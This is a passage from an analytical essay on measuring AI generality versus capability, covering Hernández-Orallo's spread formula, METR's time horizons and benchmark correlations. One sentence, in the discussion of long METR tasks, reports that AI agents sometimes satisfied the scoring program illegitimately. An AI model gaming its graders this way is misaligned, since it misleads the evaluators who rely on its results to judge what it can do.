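A curve that drops in a single step from full success to complete failure has all its successes at the lowest possible difficulties, so its spread is zero. Any other curve with the same area includes failures on tasks easier than some the agent solves. Exchanging a success on a hard task for one on an easier task always reduces the spread. The square root puts the spread, S, in the same units as difficulty. Generality is 1/S, so it is infinite for any step, whether the step is at difficulty 2 or 200.

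For curves that never rise, spread is easier to understand if we treat the agent as having many separate skills, each of which works perfectly up to some limit and not at all beyond it. Capability is then the average of these limits, and spread is their standard deviation. The specialist's limits are 4, 0, 0 and 0, so its capability is 1 and its spread is about 1.7. The assistant's limits are all 1, so it has the same capability and no spread.

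Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo tried a different formula. They calculated the variance of the agent's results at each level of difficulty, added these variances and took the reciprocal. A step again gets infinite generality, because its results never vary within a level. But so does an agent that fails every easy task and solves every hard one. The formula based on the first moment avoids this problem, because it depends on which levels the agent succeeds at.

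If difficulty reflects the effort that a task demands, M is the total effort behind the agent's successes. Hernández-Orallo uses this to explain why capability and generality might rise together in nature. Suppose an animal can already do everything up to difficulty 10, and 10.5 more units of effort are available to improve it. Extending its full coverage to difficulty 11 would use that effort and add 1 to its capability. Extending only a tenth of its skills, to difficulty 17.6, would take about the same effort but add only 0.76. If all difficulties matter equally, the general improvement is the better use of the effort.

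He also simulated 200 agents that succeeded at random. Their capability and generality were uncorrelated (−0.01), but after he removed the agents that were least capable or used the most effort for their level of capability, the correlation among the rest was 0.62. The formula helps explain this increase, because it implies that an agent that uses little effort for its capability has little spread. The simulation shows how scarce resources would affect the correlation, but not how scarce they are for real animals or machines.

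### Three agents compared

Suppose a test covers difficulties from 0 to 10. One agent succeeds at everything up to 2 and nothing beyond. Another succeeds at 80% of the tasks at every difficulty. A third fails everything up to 5 and succeeds at everything above 5.

| Agent succeeds at | Capability Ψ | First moment M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything up to 2 | 2 | 2 | √(4 − 4) = 0 | infinite |
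| 80% at every difficulty | 8 | 40 | √(80 − 64) = 4 | 0.25 |
| only tasks from 5 to 10 | 5 | 37.5 | √(75 − 25) = 7.1 | 0.14 |

The least capable agent is the most general. The agent that succeeds only from 5 to 10 resembles Burden's imagined version of Deep Blue, which can beat the world champion but loses to an amateur. Burden asks whether such a system would be good at chess. These formulas would give it respectable capability and very low generality.

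High generality makes an agent predictable. If a fully general agent solves one task, it also solves every easier one, so a tester who knows its capability knows what it can do. If two agents are fully general, the more capable one can do everything the other can. This may not be true when generality is limited, even if one agent's curve is higher everywhere. For example, one agent might solve 80% of the tasks at each difficulty, while another solves exactly the 20% that the first one fails.

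Raw generality is awkward to compare across tests, because one test might measure difficulty in maze steps and another in pixels of blur. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore also define a normalized version, which runs from −1 to +1. If the scale ends at q, an agent with capability Ψ can have a squared spread of anything from 0 to 2Ψ(q − Ψ). The maximum belongs to an agent that succeeds only on the hardest tasks. An agent with the same success rate at every difficulty is exactly halfway, at Ψ(q − Ψ). The normalized version compares the agent's squared spread with this halfway value:

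x = (S² − Ψ(q − Ψ)) / Ψ(q − Ψ)

The paper then defines normalized generality as minus the square root of x. This can't be right as printed, because x is negative for every agent that does better on easy tasks than on hard ones, and negative numbers have no real square root. The stated range of −1 to +1 makes sense if one takes the square root of the absolute value of x and restores x's sign before applying the minus. The three agents in the table then have normalized generalities of +1, 0 and −1. An agent whose success rate falls in a straight line from 100% at difficulty 0 to 0% at difficulty 10 gets 0.82.

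The square root makes small departures from a flat curve look large. For an agent with a capability of 5, a normalized generality of 0.3 means a spread of 4.8, compared with 5 for a flat curve, though 0.3 could be misread as almost a third of the way from a flat curve to a perfect step.

### Random slips and missing skills

A steady success rate of 80% can have different causes. One agent might be able to do every kind of task but make a careless mistake one time in five. Another might succeed at every task in eight of the test's ten subjects and fail every task in the other two. Both have the same curve, so both have a capability of 8, a spread of 4 and a normalized generality of 0. But only the second agent consistently fails at particular kinds of task, which is what a low generality score is supposed to reveal.

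The problem also arises with curves that aren't flat. Psychologists have long used models in which a person's ability fluctuates from moment to moment. If the fluctuations follow a normal distribution, the resulting curve is smooth and S-shaped, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that its spread equals the standard deviation of the distribution. An agent with one unsteady ability can have exactly the same curve as an agent with many steady but unequal skills.

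Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report offers a remedy in which the tester estimates how often the agent would succeed at each task and counts the task as accomplished only if the rate is above some threshold, such as 70%. The careless agent then accomplishes everything, so its capability rises to 10 and its spread drops to 0. The agent with two missing subjects still has a capability of 8 and a spread of 4. This works, but it requires repeated attempts at the same task, which are hard to arrange for people because they remember the answers. The threshold also means that a small difference in success rate can greatly change the result. With a 70% threshold, an agent that gets every task right 69% of the time would have a capability of zero.

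The 2021 definition uses average success rates with no threshold, so it doesn't separate slips from missing skills. It treats generality as a question to ask before identifying the subjects in which an agent might specialize. The formula leaves out subjects so that the result doesn't depend on how a tester divides tasks into them, since a different division can change which agent looks even. This is a fair reason, but it means that a low score is only a reason to look for missing skills, and a tester who wants to find them still has to break the results down by subject.

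The formula also gives the same spread to a flat success rate of 20% and one of 80%. The newcomer who solved the proofs, routes and letters at all four levels but none of the schedules has a spread of 1.7, the same as the specialist who solved only the proofs. Most people would call the newcomer more general, but the formula measures how unequal an agent's limits are, and three high limits with one low limit are as unequal as one high limit with three low ones. The two agents differ in breadth and capability.

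The formula also doesn't account for subjects the test leaves out. A pocket calculator is almost perfectly general on a test of multiplication. The proportions of the included subjects matter too. If half of the sixteen tasks at each level were proofs instead of a quarter, the specialist's capability would double from 1 to 2 even though the specialist hadn't changed. The measure meets Burden's requirement that capability shouldn't depend on the mix of difficulties, but capability still depends on the mix of subjects. Hernández-Orallo's theoretical answer is to draw tasks so that every possible solution of a given difficulty is equally likely. This is feasible for small artificial worlds, but nobody has a list of all the solutions to everyday tasks.

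### Near the ends of the scale

On a scale from 0 to 10, an agent with a capability of 5 can have a spread as high as 7.1. The maximum falls to 4.2 at a capability of 9 and to 1.4 at 9.9, because an agent that succeeds at nearly everything has few failures that could occur at unexpected difficulties. The limits of the test alone can therefore create a correlation between capability and generality. For example, agents that succeed at random, regardless of difficulty, have a spread of 5 if their capability is 5, 3 if it is 9, and about 1 if it is 9.9. In the upper half of the scale, the more capable of these agents would appear more general, even though they all have flat curves.

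The same thing happens to agents with low capability, which have few successes to scatter. Hernández-Orallo analysed the 2015 World Computer Chess Championship, using each opponent's final score as its difficulty. Of the nine entrants, the program with the lowest capability had the highest raw generality, 2.28, while the program with the highest capability had 0.64. An agent that fails every task has zero spread and therefore infinite generality, so the new measure shares this flaw with the plain variance.

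Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have two answers. One is the normalized version, which compares each agent only with what is possible at its own capability. All the random agents in the example above get a normalized generality of 0, so the false correlation disappears. The other is to include some tasks so easy that every agent always succeeds and some so hard that every agent always fails, so that no agent is near either end of the range. They accept that they couldn't always do this. In a test of object recognition, they found a correlation of 0.92 between capability and normalized generality, and they warn that the narrow range of difficulties might have caused it.

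Normalization can, however, give a more capable agent a lower generality score even when its spread is the same. Suppose an agent solves everything up to difficulty 3 and half of the tasks from 3 to 7. Its spread is 2 and its normalized generality is 0.92. A better agent solves everything up to 6 and half of the tasks from 6 to 10. Its curve has the same shape and spread, but its normalized generality is only 0.87, because less spread is possible near the top of the difficulty scale.

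More seriously, the normalized score depends on where the test ends. The agent that succeeds 80% of the time at every difficulty up to 10 has a spread of 4 and a normalized generality of 0. If the tester adds tasks of difficulty 10 to 20 and the agent fails them all, its spread is still 4, but its normalized generality jumps to 0.91. The agent hasn't changed, and the tester has learned only that it can't do very hard tasks. Including very hard tasks, as the paper recommends, therefore raises normalized scores. Raw spread is safer for comparing agents on one wide-ranging test. Normalized scores from different tests are comparable only if the tests extend about equally far beyond what the agents can do.

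### The choice of a difficulty scale

Testers often have several reasonable ways to number the same difficulties. The size of a square maze, for example, could be its side length or its number of cells. The two scales put mazes in the same order but space them differently. Suppose agent A solves every maze with a side of up to 4 and half of those with sides from 4 to 8, while agent B solves every maze with a side of up to 10 and half of those with sides from 10 to 13.

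| Difficulty scale | Spread of A | Spread of B | More general agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of side | 2 | 1.5 | B |
| Number of cells | 24 | 34.5 | A |

Changing the scale doesn't change which mazes each agent solves. Which agent is more general depends on whether the gap between sides of 10 and 13 is smaller than the gap between sides of 4 and 8, and the mazes themselves don't determine that. A perfect step is the exception, because it remains a step with zero spread however the tester stretches the scale.

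Capability has the same weakness. The specialist and the assistant both have a capability of 1 only if the four levels of the test are equally wide. If level 1 were twice as wide as the others, the assistant's capability would be 2 and the specialist's 1.25.

Hernández-Orallo accepts that even switching to a logarithmic scale changes the area under the curve, but he replies that some scales make more sense than others, especially those that measure difficulty as an amount of a resource that can be added up, such as memory or computing effort. His preferred general scale comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. On this scale, a task's difficulty is the lowest total, among all programs that solve it, of the program's length plus the logarithm of the number of steps it needs. The length depends on the programming language, but a program written in one language will run in another if a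 translator comes with it, so changing languages can add at most the length of the translator. Hernández-Orallo argues that this also limits any resulting change in spread to at most a constant that is the same for every agent.

This is a better foundation than an arbitrary scale, but the constant may be large compared with the difficulty of simple tasks. He notes that results for very limited systems depend more on the choice of language. The argument also compares only versions of Levin's scale, so it gives no reason for a tester who measures a maze's difficulty by its number of cells to switch to that scale. For many practical tasks, nobody can calculate difficulty on Levin's scale.

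Extrinsic scales avoid this calculation but make an agent's result depend on the other agents in the group. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe what could happen if someone added many copies of an odd specialist to a group of AI systems. The tasks the specialist does well would count as easy because so many agents solved them, and the ordinary systems would seem like the odd ones. This is a practical concern because AI systems are very easy to copy, but it doesn't affect intrinsic scales.

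A single scale must also cover different subjects. The table of sixteen tasks assumes that a level-2 proof is as hard as a level-2 letter, and if proofs are harder, an agent that is equally good at both will appear to have a gap. Later work has moved away from a single scale. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses ADeLe, a system that rates each task on many scales, each for a different aspect of difficulty, and has produced separate ability scores for 21 language models. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the basic capabilities were chosen in advance instead of extracted from a population's scores. Using many scales makes the ratings more informative, but it also replaces one curve with many, so it is again unclear how to combine them into a single measure of generality.

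### How capability and generality merge again

Some recent work on AI uses the word "generality" for quantities that don't separate it from capability. One such quantity is average performance, the first of Dhar and colleagues' two definitions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses essentially the same definition but adds that the agent has a fixed budget of resources such as computing power.

If all difficulties are equally likely, this average is capability divided by the length of the scale, so "generality" in these papers means what Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call capability. The agent that succeeds 80% of the time at every difficulty gets 0.8, and the agent that solves everything up to difficulty 2 gets 0.2. The 2021 measure ranks them in the opposite order.

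*The Relativity of AGI* also offers a stricter version, which is the highest standard that an agent meets on nearly all tasks. If "nearly all" means 90%, the agent that makes random slips scores 0.8, since it has an 80% chance of success at every task, while the agent that can't do two of the ten subjects scores zero. This version can therefore distinguish slips from missing skills, which spread can't do. But it doesn't account for difficulty, so an agent that solves everything up to difficulty 8 and nothing harder also scores zero, even though it fails only on the hardest tasks, as every limited agent eventually must.

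For their second definition, Dhar and colleagues adopt the agent characteristic curve and make generality the reciprocal of a spread. They credit this relation to the 2021 paper. The reciprocal does come from there, but their spread has a different formula:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks at which the agent succeeds. The new formula measures how far the successes are spread around that average, whereas the original measures how far they are from being packed as tightly as possible at the easy end. For an agent that solves everything up to difficulty L and nothing beyond it, the new formula gives L³/12, which is 5.3 when L is 4 and 42.7 when L is 8. The more capable agent therefore counts as less general, although neither agent fails any task below its limit. The original formula gives zero for both.

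| Agent succeeds at | Average performance | Original spread | Spread in Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything up to 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.3 |
| everything up to 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 6.5 |
| only tasks from 5 to 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 80% at every difficulty | 0.8 | 4 | 8.2 |

By the new formula, the agent that fails every task up to level 5 is more general than the agent that solves every task up to level 8. This contradicts the paper's explanation that a small spread means success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline. The formula gives no extra weight to easy tasks, so moving all of an agent's successes five levels up the scale would leave its spread unchanged.

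An additional success never reduces this spread, so by this measure an agent can't become more general by solving more tasks, and the most general agent is one that succeeds at nothing. Dividing by the area under the curve, as one would to get an ordinary variance, wouldn't solve the problem. The squared spreads of the steps at 4 and 8 would become 1.3 and 5.3, so the more capable agent would still count as less general.

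The two definitions in the paper therefore mix generality with capability in opposite directions. Solving more tasks always makes an agent more general under the average, and never does under the spread. This error doesn't affect the paper's argument that agents with the same average can behave very differently, because that argument relies only on the curve. It does affect the conclusion that evaluators should measure generality, because the paper's two theorems about the benefits of testing on many tasks concern only the average. According to one of them, averaging over 100 independent tasks instead of one makes the estimate of accuracy about ten times more precise. A tester would then know the agent's average very well, but not whether it failed on the hardest tasks or the easiest.

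## Tests graded by difficulty in people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to people, other animals and computer programs in thirteen analyses. For each, they report the correlation between capability and generality across the agents, and the agents' mean normalized generality, which is 1 for a perfect step and 0 for a flat curve. Low generality can mean that the agents have gaps in their abilities or that the difficulty scale doesn't match what those agents find hard. The same uncertainty affects tests of current AI by METR, a nonprofit that grades tasks by how long they take people.

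### Mazes and letter series

In the largest study, 496 people tried 23 mazes each. Solving a maze meant finding a route through a lattice that collected as many dots as possible. The mazes ranged from 8.88 to 19.41 on an intrinsic difficulty scale. Mean normalized generality was 0.31. A person with this score has a squared spread only 10% smaller than that of a flat curve, so the difficulty of a maze is a weak guide to whether that person will solve it.

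About 13% of the participants had negative scores, because they did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that these people used strategies that suit only some mazes, such as always going for the nearest dots or staying near the middle. With only 23 mazes per person, though, a few careless mistakes on easy mazes could also make a score negative.

In a factor analysis of the same results, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general. This can happen partly because right-or-wrong answers to items of very different difficulty can't correlate strongly. Suppose 90% of people solve an easy maze, 10% solve a hard one, and everyone who solves the hard one also solves the easy one. The correlation between the two mazes is only 0.11, even though nobody has a gap.

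Capability and generality were almost unrelated in the mazes, with a correlation of 0.03. Given the sample size, a true correlation below about −0.06 or above 0.12 is unlikely.

In the letter-series study, 48 people and 12 programs had to continue a sequence, such as a, c, e, g, or fill in a missing letter. The difficulties of the 35 series came from Levin's scale, which is based on the programs that can solve a task. People's mean normalized generality was 0.45, so this scale is a fair guide to which series people find hard, even though it makes no reference to human minds. More capable people also tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36.

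Two of the programs worked only with arithmetic progressions. Their capability was high, between 11 and 12, but they were less general than most people. They solved some difficult arithmetic progressions but missed simple series that followed other patterns. MagicHaskeller, which constructs programs from examples and is not specific to letter series, scored near the middle of the human range on both measures.

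Six other programs each gave the same letter for every series. Five had low generality, as expected. The sixth, which always answered "a", looked more general only because "a" happened to be the right answer to a few easy series. A short test can therefore make a program with no relevant ability look more general than it is.

In a separate benchmark of 140 experiments, some simple programs that learned by trial and error were more general than people, though the two had similar capability overall.

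### Images, odors and flowers

For object recognition, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used data that Rajalingham and colleagues had collected from 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks. The task was to look at a distorted picture of an object, such as a zebra, for a tenth of a second and then pick the same object from two clear pictures. Difficulty depended on how the picture was distorted. People had the highest capability and generality, and one network came second on both.

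The correlation of 0.92 between the two measures is doubtful because it rests on only eight points, one for each species or network, and because the range of difficulties was narrow. Comparing scores on the easiest pictures is simpler and more informative. People and macaques always scored above 0.6 on these, while every network sometimes scored lower.

Ten rats took a memory test in which they had to tell a new odor from one they had already smelled, with up to 72 odors in a session. Difficulty was the number of odors to remember. The rats' success declined slightly and gradually as that number rose, and their mean normalized generality was only 0.28. This pattern does not match the assumption behind the usual score, which is the number of correct choices a rat makes in a row from the start. Researchers who use that score assume that a rat remembers perfectly up to some limit and then fails.

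Lucky guesses don't fully account for such a low score. A rat that remembered 36 odors perfectly and guessed after that would score about 0.82 when memory load ranges from 0 to 72 odors. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that the rats may not have had a fixed memory limit. For example, if the hard trials were the ones with two similar odors, a rat could pass every trial up to some level of similarity and fail every trial above it, yet look erratic when the trials are ordered by memory load.

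The flower study shows how much the results depend on the difficulty scale. It used a well-known set of 150 irises, and 419 programs had to name each flower's species from the length and width of its petals and sepals. One scale was the share of the ten most similar flowers that belonged to a different species. The other was the number of questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower.

| Difficulty scale | Mean normalized generality | Correlation with capability | Most capable program |
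|---|---|---|---|
| Similar flowers of another species | 0.75 | −0.32 | a neural network |
| Questions in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 | a linear discriminant |

Both analyses used the same answers from the programs, but the more capable programs tended to be less general on the first scale and slightly more general on the second.

### Diminishing returns under a new definition

The remaining seven analyses took difficulty from the performance of other agents.

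| Tasks | Agents | Mean normalized generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 2005 championship | 12 programs | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Chess, 2015 championship | 9 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 45 Atari games, compared with a human | 23 AI systems | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| The same games, by rank | 23 AI systems and a human | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| 49 other video games | 23 AI systems | 0.78 | 0.02 |
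| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | humans, chimpanzees and orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The figures for the 2015 chess championship are probably a copying error. They are identical to the paper's figures for people and programs combined on the letter series, and they contradict its statement that generality was higher in 2015 than in 2005. Generality is high in the rest of the table, partly because of how extrinsic scales work. If opponents count as difficult when they beat most of the field, the average chess program must do worse against them.

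Hernández-Orallo and colleagues redefined Spearman's law of diminishing returns as a prediction that more capable agents will be less general. Their results don't support it. Ten of the thirteen correlations are positive, the median is 0.11, and the only sizable negative one is for the irises on the first scale.

Their further conclusion, that the evidence suggests "rather the opposite", is less secure because the strongest positive correlation is the doubtful one from object recognition and several of the samples are tiny. For example, the correlation of 0.16 observed in ten rats is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The best evidence that capability and generality rise together comes from the 48 people who did the letter series, but results from the 496 people who did the mazes are good evidence that this doesn't always happen.

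The 2021 results are compatible with Spearman's original law and with Blum and Holling's evidence for it, because that law is about how strongly test scores correlate in more able and less able groups. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did split the maze participants at the median capability, but they compared the generality of individuals in each half. The new version of the law is about whether individuals become more uneven as they become more capable, and in these data they mostly don't.

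### Language models that miss easy questions

Three years later, some of the same researchers tested several generations of three families of language models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., 2024). They used problems such as addition and anagrams, graded by how hard people find them. The newer models were more capable, solving many more of the hard problems, but they still failed some of the easy ones, so there was no level of difficulty below which a user could fully rely on them. They were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where older models had declined to answer.

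Suppose an older model solves 90% of the tasks in the easier half of a difficulty scale from 0 to 10 and 10% of those in the harder half, while a newer model solves 90% and 60%. Capability rises from 5 to 7.5, and spread rises from 2.2 to 3.4. The larger spread makes the newer model less general, even though it is better at the hard tasks and no worse at the easy ones. This result is reasonable if generality measures predictability, because a user who sees the newer model solve hard problems has more reason to be surprised when it fails an easy one.

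The models in that study are now several generations old. The most extensive evidence on recent models comes from METR's tests, which cover a much wider range of difficulty.

### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so an AI with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

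METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. This is an extrinsic difficulty scale, but it relies on people rather than on other AI systems, so adding more copies of a model to the comparison doesn't change it. METR then fits a curve to each AI's results:

ln(success rate / failure rate) = β × log₂(h / t)

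Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a typical slope of 0.6, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

The slope also links the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, the length at which the AI succeeds four times out of five. At that point the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Two AIs with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ considerably:

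| | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% horizon | 1.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 95% | 99.8% |
| Success on 32-hour tasks | 23% | 8% |
| Spread, in doublings | 3.0 | 1.5 |

If each doubling of human time counts as one unit of difficulty, the 50% horizon measures capability and the slope determines generality. The AI with the steeper slope is twice as general. It fails far fewer short tasks but completes fewer very long ones.

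These results depend on measuring difficulty in doublings. Measuring it in hours instead would make the area under the curve with a slope of 0.6 infinite, because success falls so slowly on very long tasks. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good interval scale, meaning one on which each unit is the same amount of improvement.

There is also evidence that difficulty for AI doesn't rise equally with each doubling of the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without METR's assumption that it does. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. An AI that fails some two-minute tasks and completes some half-hour ones therefore looks uneven on METR's scale, although those tasks are about equally hard for AIs.

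### Consistent failures on software tasks

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures posted at the time in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a slope of about 0.56.

A simple theory, which METR credits to the philosopher Toby Ord, predicts a longer 80% horizon for GPT-5 than the observed 25 minutes. It treats a long task as a series of steps, each with the same small chance of a fatal mistake, so the chance of success falls exponentially with length. The 80% horizon would then be 32% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes. The difference suggests that something besides length makes tasks hard for the model.

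METR now runs each task six times. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every task, it would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64. Most of its failures near its time horizon therefore came from tasks that were consistently beyond it rather than from random slips, although people could do those tasks about as quickly as the ones it always completed.

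As models have improved, their slopes have changed little. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar slopes for weak and strong models on its software tasks, competitive programming and a mathematics contest. METR also reports very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, which would diverge if slopes were becoming much shallower. In these areas, models became far more capable without becoming noticeably more or less general, at least when difficulty is measured in doublings. This agrees with the 2021 finding that more capable systems aren't usually less general.

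On a set of difficult science questions, by contrast, the link between the time humans needed and the model's success was strong for GPT-4 Turbo and weak for the much better Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was close to the maximum score, and its few remaining errors may have had causes other than difficulty, such as mistakes in the answer key, which METR wanted to investigate. The weaker link may therefore not be a sign of diminishing returns.

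### Horizons in 2026

Horizons have grown quickly, and estimates of them have become less precise. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the later interval is so wide because the model was close to the limit of what the test could measure. In January she had expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours.

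By June, even the hardest tasks were too few for METR (2026) to put an upper bound on the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5, which it tested on 38 of them. The model solved some tasks that no earlier public model had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success.

METR added much longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles every 3.6 months. If the slope is still about 0.6, a 50% horizon of 40 hours means an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, or one working day.

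The growth rate is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

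Problems with the longest tasks also affect the slope, and so the apparent generality of an AI. In the task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. Random errors in these times make some hard tasks look easy and some easy tasks look hard, which makes the fitted curve shallower. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the AI had satisfied the scoring program illegitimately. If such successes stay in the data, the AI looks more capable and less general than it is.

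Small numbers of tasks also make results unreliable. A commenter in the forum discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* noticed that two families of models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. These models may really fail easier tasks while solving harder ones. But *How to game the METR plot* points out that the 2025 estimates relied on 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so a few unusual tasks could produce the same pattern.

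### Software and other kinds of work

A steep slope on METR's main test would show that an AI is consistent across software tasks, but not that it can do other kinds of work. METR's 2025 comparison used nine existing benchmarks to estimate horizons in several areas.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
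| Using a computer by way of its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | about the same |
| Driving a car | measured differently | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | no meaningful estimate | not applicable |

The gap between programming and using a computer is large. In one computer-use benchmark, 75% of the failures its developers examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks, so a single weak skill may have shortened the horizon for the whole area. These figures are for 2025 models, which current models far surpass, but in January 2026 METR still described horizons as differing between areas by orders of magnitude.

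Clip length was a poor measure of difficulty for video questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67% on clips of 30 to 60 minutes. METR concluded that a long video needn't involve more steps than a short one, and sensibly left video out. A naive calculation would have given the model an enormous horizon and very low generality. METR also left out other areas where the slope was below 0.25 for most models. This avoids meaningless horizons, but it could also discard an area in which the models really were erratic.

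For computer use, METR had only overall scores, which weren't enough to estimate both the slope and the horizon. It assumed the usual slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce each score. The results are therefore evidence of how capable the models were at using computers, but not of how consistent they were.

A test that combined several areas would reveal gaps between them that a separate slope for each area does not show. Suppose an AI has a slope of 1.2 in both software and computer use, but its 50% horizon is 8 hours in software and 7.5 minutes in computer use. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of task at every length, it succeeds at 75% of the 7.5-minute tasks, 50% of the one-hour tasks and 25% of the eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 6 minutes on this test, compared with 3.6 hours in software alone, although it is highly consistent within each area.

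Something similar may happen in real work, where a single job involves many kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. All of these tasks are part of AI research, so success rates can differ widely even within one occupation.

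Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for the companies' internal work. Faisal reports Naam's results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam compared real work with projections from benchmark scores, not with METR's measurements of the same models, so the projections may account for part of the gap. But if OpenAI's agents succeed on 80% of 16-minute tasks and 46% of tasks that take around three hours, their slope is roughly 0.45, shallower than the typical 0.6, as one would expect from a more varied mix of tasks.

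Burden distinguishes whether a test measures what it should under test conditions from whether its results carry over outside the test. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check most of the answers. In the November update, METR therefore added a few tasks that require judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

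Models are also improving at tasks that require judgment. On evaluation design, METR's staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. But METR doesn't yet have enough judgment tasks to estimate how quickly success falls as the tasks get harder, so it is unclear whether models fail them because the tasks are hard or because the models lack a skill they require.

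## Correlations among AI benchmark scores

METR tests one AI at a time, but researchers have also looked for general intelligence by comparing many AIs on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. They borrow the method from the study of human g, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, and a single factor accounts for most of the differences in their scores. Like human g, this factor describes a population, so it can't show how general any one model is.

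### Models as test-takers

The researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, rescales every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, and r isn't negative, the first principal component accounts for this share of the variance:

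share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Four benchmarks with pairwise correlations of 0.9 give a share of 92.5%, and four uncorrelated ones still give 25%. If the correlations are unequal, the share is at least what the formula gives for their average.

In small samples, chance correlations raise the share further. Researchers check for this with parallel analysis, in which they repeat the analysis on shuffled or random scores and keep a component only if it is larger than nearly all of those from the random data.

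Percentages from different studies aren't always comparable, because some are shares of the total variance and others are shares of the common variance, which leaves out whatever is specific to one benchmark. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports both for 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each a model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance, and the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

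Models are also less independent of each other than people are. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,272 models on 56 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from law to physics, and found a median correlation between subjects of 0.916. But about 98% of the models were variants that hobbyists and other outside developers had made from a small number of original models, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,272 independent cases.

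### One large factor

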